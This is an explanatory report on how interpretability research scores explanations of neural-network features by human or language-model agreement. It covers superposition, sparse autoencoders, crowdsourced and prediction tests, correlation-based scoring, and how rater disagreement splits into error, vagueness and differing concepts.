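# Whose concepts count when interpretability is scored by human agreement

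## How human judgement became the measure of what a feature means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often take a network apart into small pieces and write a short description, or explanation, of each one, such as "responds to dog snouts" or "responds to text in Arabic script". They use scores to tell good explanations from bad ones, and many of these scores depend on whether people, or a language model standing in for them, judge an explanation to be right. In this report, such scores are called human-agreement scores, and the people who judge the explanations are called raters.

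### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network turns an image or a passage of text into lists of numbers and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic. The activations of one part of the network are the numbers it produces for a given input. A neuron is a single position in one of these lists, and researchers say it fires when its number is high.

Neurons would be easier to interpret if each stood for one thing, and some nearly do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in an image classifier that reliably detect curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

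The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. (In this report, a feature is a neuron or a direction that may stand for something.) Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in toy networks that had five features to store in only two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

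Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at full strength, a reading along its neighbour is about 0.3 instead of zero. If features rarely occur together, the network can tolerate these false readings or filter them out. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger networks can fit many more features with little interference. Once features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to represent several features, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains using the pigeonhole principle.

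Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues still found them in networks trained so that superposition was impossible, because a neuron that represents two features imprecisely can reduce prediction error more than a neuron that represents one feature exactly.

### Features without names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a list of activations $x$,

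$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards two things: the sum should land close to $x$, and the strengths $f_i$ should be small in total, which leaves nearly all of them at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion samples of its activations, and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed the same idea in parallel.

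This procedure involves no words. It produces a numbered direction and a record of the inputs on which that direction is active. Somebody has to look at those inputs and say what they have in common, and *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats this naming as a separate step after training. The paper's central difficulty is that the training data never contained a correct description of a learned feature, such as feature 3450, to check an explanation against.

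Feature 3450 in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary is the Arabic-script feature. Computers encode Arabic letters in their own numbered blocks, so a program can check the label without human judgement. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the text on which the feature was active. The check also showed that, in a random sample, the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and that a different feature fired in exactly those places. Few features allow a test like this. The researchers note, for example, that it would be hard to write a program that recognises text about fantasy games. They looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working, found none satisfactory, and used several signals instead. The first on their list was manual inspection of whether the features seemed interpretable.

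Researchers also turned to human judgement because explanations are written for people. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel called interpretability a "human-centric model attribute" in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* and concluded that measuring it requires experiments on humans. On this view, a description that no reader can use has failed, even if it is accurate.

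Still, it is a large step from "explanations are for people" to "features are what people recognise". Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as the presence of a concept that humans understand, but rejected this because AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, might well discover a chemical structure that nobody understands at first. They preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. That definition does not depend on human judgement, but the scoring methods reintroduced it in three ways.

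Zimmermann and colleagues use the example of a feature for feathers. They point out that feathers seldom appear alone. The photographs that activate the feature most will mostly show birds, with beaks, claws and blue sky, so an observer can't easily tell whether the network is responding to the feathers or to something else in the picture.

### Matching features to labelled images

Researchers had been studying neurons in image networks by collecting or generating pictures that activated them, which a person then had to interpret. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead matched neurons automatically to labels that people had supplied in advance. Its dataset, Broden, combined several existing image collections in which human annotators had marked scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures, most of them down to the pixel. For each neuron, or unit, the method found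 the places in the images where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared this region with the region annotators had marked for each concept. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. A unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for the concept.

Suppose Broden has outlines of birds but none of feathers. If a unit that detects feathers responds to a quarter of all the bird pixels and nothing else, its score for "bird" is 0.25, six times the cut-off, and it is labelled a bird detector. If it responds just as strongly to feather boas and quill pens, its score drops a little but the label stays the same. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden scores badly, even if any person would recognise the concept at once.

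Network Dissection also checked its automatic labels with crowd workers, who saw 15 image patches per unit and said yes or no to a proposed phrase. The check covered only units that people had already been able to describe. In the network's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, where units respond to colours and simple textures, they accepted 37% and 82%. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because both labels could fit the same patches. For example, the method gave "chequered" where a human annotator wrote "windows", and "crosswalk" where the annotator wrote "horizontal lines".

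Another of their experiments shows that the score has little to do with what a network can do. They rotated the last convolutional layer's activations, which scrambles the units but loses no information, since the next layer can rotate them back. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though the rotated network classifies images exactly as well as before.

Later methods dropped the fixed list of concepts. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) traces the sequence: MILAN trained a small network to write descriptions, CLIP-Dissect took its concepts from a model trained on images and captions, and MAIA uses a language-model agent that can edit images to test its guesses. Free-form descriptions couldn't be compared against a mask, so researchers commonly showed raters the images that most activated a unit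 next to a description and asked how well it fitted, though this procedure has its own flaws.

### Asking people to predict

A rater can also show understanding without using words. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used a design from the psychology of perception. Participants saw nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it, a choice they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

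The study tested feature visualization, a popular technique in which a computer adjusts an image until it activates a unit in a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers had been using the resulting psychedelic images as explanations for years. The images did help, and participants who saw them chose correctly 82% of the time. But participants who saw ordinary photographs, which the study had included only as a baseline, reached 92% and answered faster and with more confidence. People who had worked with such networks did no better than lay participants, to whom the experimenter described the images as the "favorite images" of a "computer program".

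For the feather unit, the two new photographs might show a heron and a lorry. A participant who thinks the unit responds to feathers picks the heron and scores a point, but so does one who thinks it responds to birds or to things by a lake. Borowski and colleagues were surprised at how often participants found the right image for units whose reference pictures seemed to have nothing in common.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the design on a much larger scale, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers on 767 units in nine vision models. They defined a unit's interpretability as the share of correct answers. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, the network from the earlier study and by then almost ten years old, although the researchers had expected that bigger models might be easier to interpret because they have more units. With photographs as the explanation,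 all the models scored around 80%, but this depended on using test images from the extreme ends of each unit's range. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply, so what participants had learned about a unit applied mainly to its strongest responses. With synthetic images as the explanation, accuracy on this harder test fell nearly to chance.

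Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, have since replaced the two-image choice, partly because people can pass it by elimination. They test SAE features instead of single neurons, and ask participants either to click where a feature will fire in a new image or to describe what it represents. The clicking task would suit the feather feature better, because participants would lose points for clicking on the heron's beak.

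### Handing the work to a language model

Human answers are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000, and language models have far more units. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) therefore used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of people.

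Their method has three steps. GPT-4 reads passages in which each word, or piece of a word, is labelled with the neuron's activation, and writes a short explanation. Then, given the explanation but not the activations, it predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each word. A program compares the predictions with the real activations and gives a higher score for a closer match. For example, a feather neuron might fire on "plume", "quill" and the "down" in "down pillow". If GPT-4 explains it as "words about birds", its predictions will be too high on "beak" and too low on "down", which will lower the score if the test passages include such words.

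The final step compares the predictions with the network's own activations, which makes this the least subjective of the methods so far. The result still depends on a reader's concepts, because the explanation has to be in words and the predictions depend on how GPT-4, which was trained on human writing, interprets "words about birds". Human contractors also provided a check by writing their own explanations for comparison and evaluating others.

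According to OpenAI's published summary, the researchers ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in three hundred, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those that humans wrote. OpenAI suggested that some neurons might respond to many unrelated things and others to a single concept that humans have no word for, two cases that can't be distinguished by the score.

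SAE features soon replaced neurons in this procedure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a human evaluator who did not know which was which rated features well above neurons, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that language-model scoring gave the same ranking. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its open pipeline at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. People now do little of the rating, and Kim and colleagues describe current practice as a loop in which language models both write and grade the explanations. Researchers who inspect features by hand typically look at around a hundred out of tens of thousands.

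### Legibility and faithfulness

Legibility and faithfulness have been conflated here. An explanation is legible if people can easily recognise what it is about, and faithful if it matches what the network computes, whether or not anyone finds it natural. "Birds" is a highly legible but wrong explanation of the feather feature. "Fine parallel strands branching from a central shaft, on birds, hats or pens" is closer to the truth, but a rater looking at nine photographs of herons would probably prefer "birds".

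Something similar happened with the best-known feature in the field. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and found what Anthropic presented as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It fires on the bridge's name in English, Japanese and Greek, and on pictures of it. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that the name describes the strongest activations, and that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. On that account, a label that is very easy to understand covers a minority of what the feature does.

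People's confidence that they understand a feature is a poor guide to whether they do. Of the six vision models that Colin and colleagues tested, participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, but they were worst at predicting where those features fire and agreed least about what the features were.

Faithfulness also depends on what the network does with a feature once it is active, which no list of activating inputs can show. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital, or it might help count sentences. In both cases, "full stops" correctly describes when the neuron fires. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests the two questions separately. The first test is whether a neuron fires on all and only the text that an explanation picks out, and the second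 is whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations made many errors on the first test and showed little causal effect on the second.

### The people behind the scores

If agreement sets the standard, it matters who is agreeing, and so far the people asked have been a fairly narrow group. Every class in Broden corresponds to an English word, and its colours to eleven common colour names. Borowski and colleagues ran two experiments in a German university laboratory, with ten and 23 participants. Most were men, and their average age was in the late twenties. Zimmermann and colleagues accepted crowd workers only from the United States, Canada, Great Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. They wanted people who could follow English instructions, and thought it unethical to offer the work where it would pay far more than other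 jobs. Colin and colleagues recruited native English speakers.

These are sensible choices for running an experiment, and they may make no difference when the task is to identify a heron. They could matter a good deal when the task is to say what the heron has in common with a quill pen, or where feathers stop and down begins. An ornithologist might notice that the feature responds to flight feathers but not to down, while a crowd worker might see birds and a speaker of another language might use a word that English lacks. Scoring by human agreement requires deciding whose answer counts as correct.

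## What a human-agreement score measures

Suppose a feature in a vision model fires on birds in flight. A researcher shows raters the nine photographs that activate it most, along with the description "outdoor scenes". The raters all agree that the description fits, because every photograph shows the outdoors. But anyone who used the description to predict which new photographs will activate the feature would usually be wrong, because most outdoor scenes contain no flying birds.

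A human-agreement score can track at least four things: whether raters agree with each other, whether they accept an explanation, whether they can predict what the feature will do, and whether the explanation is true of the model. "Outdoor scenes" scores well on agreement and acceptance but badly on prediction and truth. Two raters who write "geese" and "wings" disagree, though both may predict the feature well. Raters may also reject an accurate explanation because it contains a term they don't know, which is a particular risk with crowd workers. Colin and colleagues point out that a feature can fire in a predictable place and still be hard to describe.

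### How well a random description scores

Acceptance is easy to measure, because raters only have to say how well a description fits some pictures. It is also easy to get. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) starts with a large set of photographs and a list of words, and uses a model trained on images and captions to estimate how well each word matches each photograph. It then labels a neuron with the word whose pattern of matches across the photographs is most like the neuron's pattern of activation. In a crowdsourced study, raters gave these labels an average of 3.57 out of 5 and random descriptions an average of 2.61.

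The score of 3.57 is only a little under one point higher than the score for random descriptions, though it looks decent on its own. A photograph contains many things, so a rater who is willing to look can often find something in it that a random word fits. Without a baseline of this kind, readers can't tell how much of a study's acceptance score is due to the explanations.

### Why the strongest inputs give only half the picture

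The description "outdoor scenes" fits every photograph on the screen, so a more careful rater wouldn't solve the problem. The rater needs to see photographs of outdoor scenes that don't activate the feature.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sorts earlier evaluations by the statistic each one estimates. It lists crowd ratings like those in the Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect studies as roughly measuring recall, the share of a feature's activating inputs that fit the explanation. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the feature, so raters who see only activating inputs provide no information about it.

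Suppose a feature fires on 100 photographs in a collection of 50,000. All 100 show birds, and 90 show them in flight. The description "birds" fits all 100, but it also fits 2,900 photographs that don't activate the feature. "Birds in flight" fits 90 of the 100 and only 30 others.

| Score | "Birds" | "Birds in flight" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 90% |
| Precision | 3% | 75% |
| Correct choices between an activating and a non-activating photograph | 97% | 95% |
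| Correlation between activation and description | 0.18 | 0.82 |

"Birds" scores higher on recall than "birds in flight", even though "birds in flight" is the better explanation. "Birds" also scores higher on the two-photograph test if participants pick whichever photograph fits the description and guess when both or neither do. Only about 6% of the non-activating photographs show a bird, so a participant who wrongly expects the feature to fire on every bird rarely sees a photograph that exposes the mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* places Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment roughly in this category, which statisticians call AUC. Predicting when a feature will fire is harder than accepting a description of it, but an overly broad description can still pass a prediction test.

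Rating only the top few inputs doesn't fully measure recall. If a feature labelled "birds in flight" also fires weakly on kites and aeroplanes, the nine photographs that activate it most strongly may contain only birds, and the label will look complete. The dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature was about a label that fitted the strongest activations but left out most of the weaker ones.

### Correlation over the whole range

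Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, use correlation instead, because it takes account of inputs at every level of activation. Let $a_i$ be the feature's activation on input $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the concept in the explanation is present in that input and 0 if it is absent. With $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ as the averages over all inputs, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}}$$

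An input raises the score if the concept is present and the activation is above average, or if the concept is absent and the activation is below average. It lowers the score if the two disagree. Each of the 2,900 bird photographs that leave the feature inactive therefore lowers the score for "birds". A description that fits everything, such as "a photograph", makes $c_i$ the same for every input, so the correlation is undefined.

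The score also has a ceiling that depends on the feature. If the feature fires strongly on geese and weakly on gulls, no yes-or-no concept can match it perfectly, and even a good description will score below 1.

The raters also have a different job. They see a description and 15 images, and select the images in which the concept is present. A program, rather than the raters, scores the explanation by comparing their selections with the activations, which the raters never see. But the raters still decide where the concept applies. For example, they have to decide whether a goose running along the water with its wings out is a bird in flight, and their answer changes $c_i$. A concept boundary is the line a person draws between cases that fall under a concept and cases that don't. Correlation depends on the raters' concept boundaries, just as acceptance does.

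### Making it affordable

Correlation is expensive to use because it requires a label for every input in the collection. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one description would cost about $600, and that evaluating a few thousand neurons could cost around $1 million.

Random sampling doesn't help much, because most concepts are rare. In the invented collection, 120 of the 50,000 photographs show birds in flight, so a random sample of 180 would usually contain none.

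The researchers therefore choose images that are likely to affect the result. SigLIP, another model trained to match images with text, first estimates whether the concept is present in each image. The program then samples images in proportion to how much each should contribute to the correlation, given the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate. To allow for SigLIP's mistakes, it mixes this with uniform random sampling, which gets 20% of the weight. To correct for the uneven sampling, it gives less weight to images that were more likely to be drawn, so an image 50 times more likely to appear than under uniform sampling counts one-fiftieth as much. This method cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

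The other problem is rater error. The researchers estimate that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. That error rate would be tolerable for a common concept, but it makes the score nearly useless for a rare one. On the invented collection, a single rater with that error rate would miss about 28 of the 120 photographs of flying birds and wrongly select nearly 11,500 of the others. The correlation for "birds in flight" would fall from 0.82 to about 0.05, even though the feature and the explanation had not changed.

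The team collects several ratings for each image and combines them into a probability that the concept is present, which reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a study with 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160. Each pair needs 180 images, with three raters per image. In the 2025 version of the work, the team reported an error rate of 13% and a fall in cost from $108,000 to $720, with half as many images and two raters per image.

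To check the techniques, the researchers ran a separate experiment with ten neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. They treated the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, as the correct answers, so a rater who draws a concept's boundary differently from ImageNet is counted as wrong.

### What the cheaper test found

The main study compared five methods of explaining neurons on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2, which is roughly how well "birds" describes the flying-bird feature.

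Two of the methods, MAIA and DnD, use large language models to write detailed descriptions, but they did no better than simpler methods that choose from a list of concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues think one reason is that both focus on the strongest inputs, which makes their descriptions too specific to cover the weaker ones. A study that showed raters only the strongest inputs would tend to miss this fault, because an overly specific description fits those inputs well.

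An average score as low as 0.2 could reflect poor descriptions of neurons that respond to one kind of thing, good descriptions of neurons that respond to unrelated things, or some of each. One neuron in ViT-B/16 seemed to fire only on Alpine ibex and other mountain goats, and its explanation scored above 0.5. A neuron in ResNet-50 fired on both trains and invertebrates, so no short description could have scored well. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, make the general point that scoring a feature through a written explanation mixes up the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the feature.

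The human evaluation also relied partly on SigLIP. The researchers used it to help choose the methods for the study and the images for the raters, and in the main results they started from its estimates and adjusted them using the human ratings. The version of Linear Explanations in the study itself uses SigLIP. On ViT-B/16, Linear Explanations averaged 0.25 when SigLIP's estimates were the starting point, against 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect. Without those estimates, the averages fell to 0.10 and 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

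So the evidence that Linear Explanations beats CLIP-Dissect depends partly on a model's judgement. Two of the researchers also developed both methods. But the team also ran a test without crowd workers, using each method's explanations to look for neurons that could recognise classes the network had never trained on. Linear Explanations found the best neurons, though its lead was negligible on one of the three datasets.

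### The same network with different pictures

All of these scores also depend on which inputs the researchers use. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that changing the labelled dataset changes the explanation of the same model. A dataset can lack relevant inputs as well as labels. If it has no photographs of aeroplanes, researchers using it won't find out whether the flying-bird feature responds to them.

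Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for one of the classes the network learned to recognise. Each neuron therefore has a known correct label, such as "sea lion", and they used a language model to measure how close in meaning the method's label was to it. They kept the network and a list of 20,000 possible words the same and changed only the photographs. The average similarity was 0.53 with ImageNet photographs, which are similar to those the network had trained on, 0.39 with photographs from Broden, and 0.37 with the small images of CIFAR-100.

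The neurons were identical in all three cases. A rater who looked at the Broden photographs and agreed with the resulting label might be judging the photographs honestly and correctly while endorsing a worse account of the neuron.

### Guessing by elimination

Prediction tests have a different weakness, which Colin and colleagues demonstrated with a control experiment. They repeated the two-photograph test on two of the models that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the most activating example photographs with ones from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These examples carried almost no information about the unit, so participants should have got about 50% right.

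Participants answered 60.0% of trials correctly for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 participants). The least activating photographs were still on the screen, so participants could use them to eliminate an answer. If those photographs show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other one is probably correct. A participant can work this out without knowing what the unit responds to.

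Elimination helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32, which also affected the comparison between them. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look more interpretable. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline and got the opposite ranking, with 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32.

Another reasonable correction, besides subtraction, is to measure participants' gain over the baseline as a share of the maximum possible gain. That maximum was 40 points for ResNet-50 and about 46 for ViT-B/32, and participants achieved about 57% of it in both cases. The experiment is strong evidence that the original three-point gap meant very little, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model.

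### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues compared six vision models. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from images with class labels. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections without such labels and serve as a base for many applications. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

The researchers trained an SAE on each model. To get comparable features, they used the same 559 images for every model and picked the three features that mattered most to the model's classification of each image. Removing duplicates left between 545 and 1,305 features per model. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

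For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it fires. Some participants then did the clicking task on a new photograph. Others wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

To score a click, the researchers compare it with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap that is no hotter than the place where the participant clicked, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for a spot of average heat. The score is

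$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest spot scores 1. For example, if a spot of average heat is hotter than 70% of the image, a click on a spot hotter than 94% of the image scores 0.9.

The written descriptions get two scores. The plausibility score uses CLIP to measure how well a description matches small crops of the nine photographs, taken around the places where the feature fires most. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature score about 0.19. The agreement score uses a language model to measure how similar different participants' descriptions of the same feature are in meaning.

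The crops are meant to encourage precise descriptions. The paper gives the example of a feature for a stingray's eyes. When CLIP compared descriptions with the full photographs, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312. With the crops, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290 and "stingray" scored 0.261. The choice to use crops therefore determined whether the score favored naming the part over naming only the animal.

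| Model | Learned from | Locating (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
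| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size, on locating, plausibility and agreement. The three scores rose and fell together across the models, which is some evidence that they measure something in common.

Participants' confidence didn't follow the same pattern, as DINOv2 shows, but it wasn't always misleading, since they were least confident about SigLIP, which also did poorly. Across the six models, confidence correlated with plausibility at 0.34 and with agreement at 0.30.

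The locating and plausibility scores depend on other models and methods for the right answers. The heatmaps are estimates of where a feature fires, and when the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, every model's score fell. ViT-B stayed on top with 73.8, but ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B's advantage therefore looks fairly secure, unlike ViT-S's. The plausibility scoring used CLIP to judge descriptions of every model's features, including CLIP's own. When the researchers repeated this scoring with six other models instead of CLIP, ViT-B still scored highest among the five models of its size and SigLIP lowest.

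The features also depend partly on the method. When the researchers trained a second SAE on each model from a different random starting point, the second SAEs recovered 84% of DINOv2's features but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. Leaving out the features that didn't reappear changed no model's locating score by more than 3.3 points.

Clicking in the right place may take less understanding than the design assumes. A participant who ignored the examples and always clicked on the main object would probably score above 50 for many features. A control with uninformative examples, like the earlier one, would show how far above.

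### What goes with a high score

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that might explain the differences. They found no significant relationship between interpretability and performance on classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping parts into objects, and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a moderate trade-off could easily exist without reaching significance. All six correlations for classification and for dividing images into regions were in fact negative, from −0.48 to −0.77.

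The strongest relationship was with locality, the degree to which a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the locating score and 0.99 with plausibility. This makes sense, because participants can see where to look when a heatmap has one bright spot, but have to guess what a large area has in common when the heatmap is diffuse. The scoring formula doesn't seem to be responsible, since a random click scores $0.75 - p_\mu/2$ on average, which is lower for concentrated features because nearly all of the image is then cooler than average. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on locating.

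The other relationship was with human categories, which psychologists measure by asking people which things are more alike. The questions can be coarse, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, or fine, such as comparing two species of butterfly. Models that matched people's coarse judgements had more interpretable features. In THINGS, a large dataset of such judgements, the correlations with locating, plausibility and agreement were 0.84 or 0.85. In a second dataset, Levels, they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not statistically significant. Matching people's fine judgements made no clear difference.

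Six models are too few to separate the two explanations, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse similarity may go together. If the second explanation is right, a model scores higher partly because it groups things roughly as people do. The researchers suggest that foundation models may have developed features that work well for the task but are hard for people to interpret, and that training on people's odd-one-out judgements could close part of the gap. Such training would raise the score by changing the model's categories rather than by better explaining the ones it already has.

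## Rater disagreement as error, vagueness or difference in concepts

Suppose three raters look at a photograph of a goose running along the water with its wings out. Two say it shows a bird in flight and one says it doesn't. The dissenting rater may have clicked the wrong box, may have found the case hard to judge, or may use "in flight" only for birds that have left the water.

A wrong click is an error that the researcher should correct. If the goose is a borderline case of flight, the most accurate label may lie between yes and no. If one rater has a stricter concept of flight than the others, neither answer is a mistake. Three raters voting once each can't show which of these caused the disagreement.

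### Asking the same rater twice

Researchers can learn more by putting the same question to the same people again, preferably after they have forgotten their first answers.

| Source of disagreement | The same rater, asked again | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Changes the answer | Mostly agree with each other |
| Borderline case | Often changes the answer | Waver on the same items |
| Different concept | Gives the same answer | Give a different answer, just as consistently |

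Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express a similar idea as a sum, which they adapt from survey research and psychological testing. The label that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ is the error from the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ is the rater's lasting tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. In a dataset of people's judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers found evidence for all three kinds of variation. They also developed a version in which the true label can differ from rater to rater.

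One of their examples shows the limits of asking raters the same question twice. Two people judge whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge says "true" both times, and the other says "false" both times, which is consistent but wrong. Similarly, a rater who believes that bats are birds will reliably label flying bats as birds in flight. Repeating the question can rule out a wrong click, but it can't distinguish a different concept from a false belief. A follow-up question can sometimes distinguish them. The rater who believes bats are birds would probably change the answer on learning that they are mammals, but no fact about geese would change the mind of someone who reserves "in flight" for birds in the air.

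### Cups, bookends and darts

In 1973 the linguist William Labov varied the height and width of containers and asked people whether each was a cup or a bowl. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, report that Labov's participants largely agreed about the extreme shapes and disagreed about the ones in between.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students judge, for 540 pairs of items and categories, whether the item belonged to the category. The students judged the same pairs again a month later. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't, and they stuck to those answers. They disagreed with each other about items like bookends, and often changed their own answers about them. Across all the pairs, 17% of answers went against the majority, and students changed 12% of their answers in the second session.

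Comparing those two percentages shows that wavering can't explain all the disagreement. If the students had no lasting differences, it would be as if each had decided about bookends by tossing the same weighted coin on both occasions. With a coin that gave "no" 30% of the time, 30% of answers would go against the majority, and students would change their answers 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. Whatever the weighting, changed answers would be at least as common as minority answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that they were less common, so some of the disagreement must have come from lasting differences between students.

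Those differences can take two forms, which Verheyen and Storms (2013) set out to separate in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*. Two people may both think that a sport has to be strenuous but disagree about how strenuous. They have the same criterion and different cut-offs, so whoever accepts darts will also accept hiking, which takes more effort. Other people may care more about rules and competition, and so accept darts before hiking. A difference in cut-offs can't explain why people rank the items in different orders.

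Verheyen and Storms asked 250 students to sort items into eight categories, and used a statistical model to look for groups of people with different orderings of the items. In five of the categories, they found more than one group. One group accepted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time and hiking only 40% of the time, while the other group did the reverse.

A person can also switch criteria. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked 60 students about 132 items, most of them borderline, twice, a month apart. The students changed their answers on 16% of the questions about ordinary categories such as fish and tools, and on 19% of those about improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. There were only eight items, including goldfish, tennis and hammers, on which no student changed their answer.

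The researchers then fitted the same kind of model, which placed 73% of the students in a different group the second time for at least one of the six categories. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a student whose answers fit both groups about equally well could be placed in either. But the result weakens the case for treating every changed answer as a mistake. Someone might count chess as a sport while thinking about competition, then exclude it a month later while thinking about exercise. So the rate of changed answers is better treated as an upper limit on careless errors than as a measure of them.

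### How many concepts share a word

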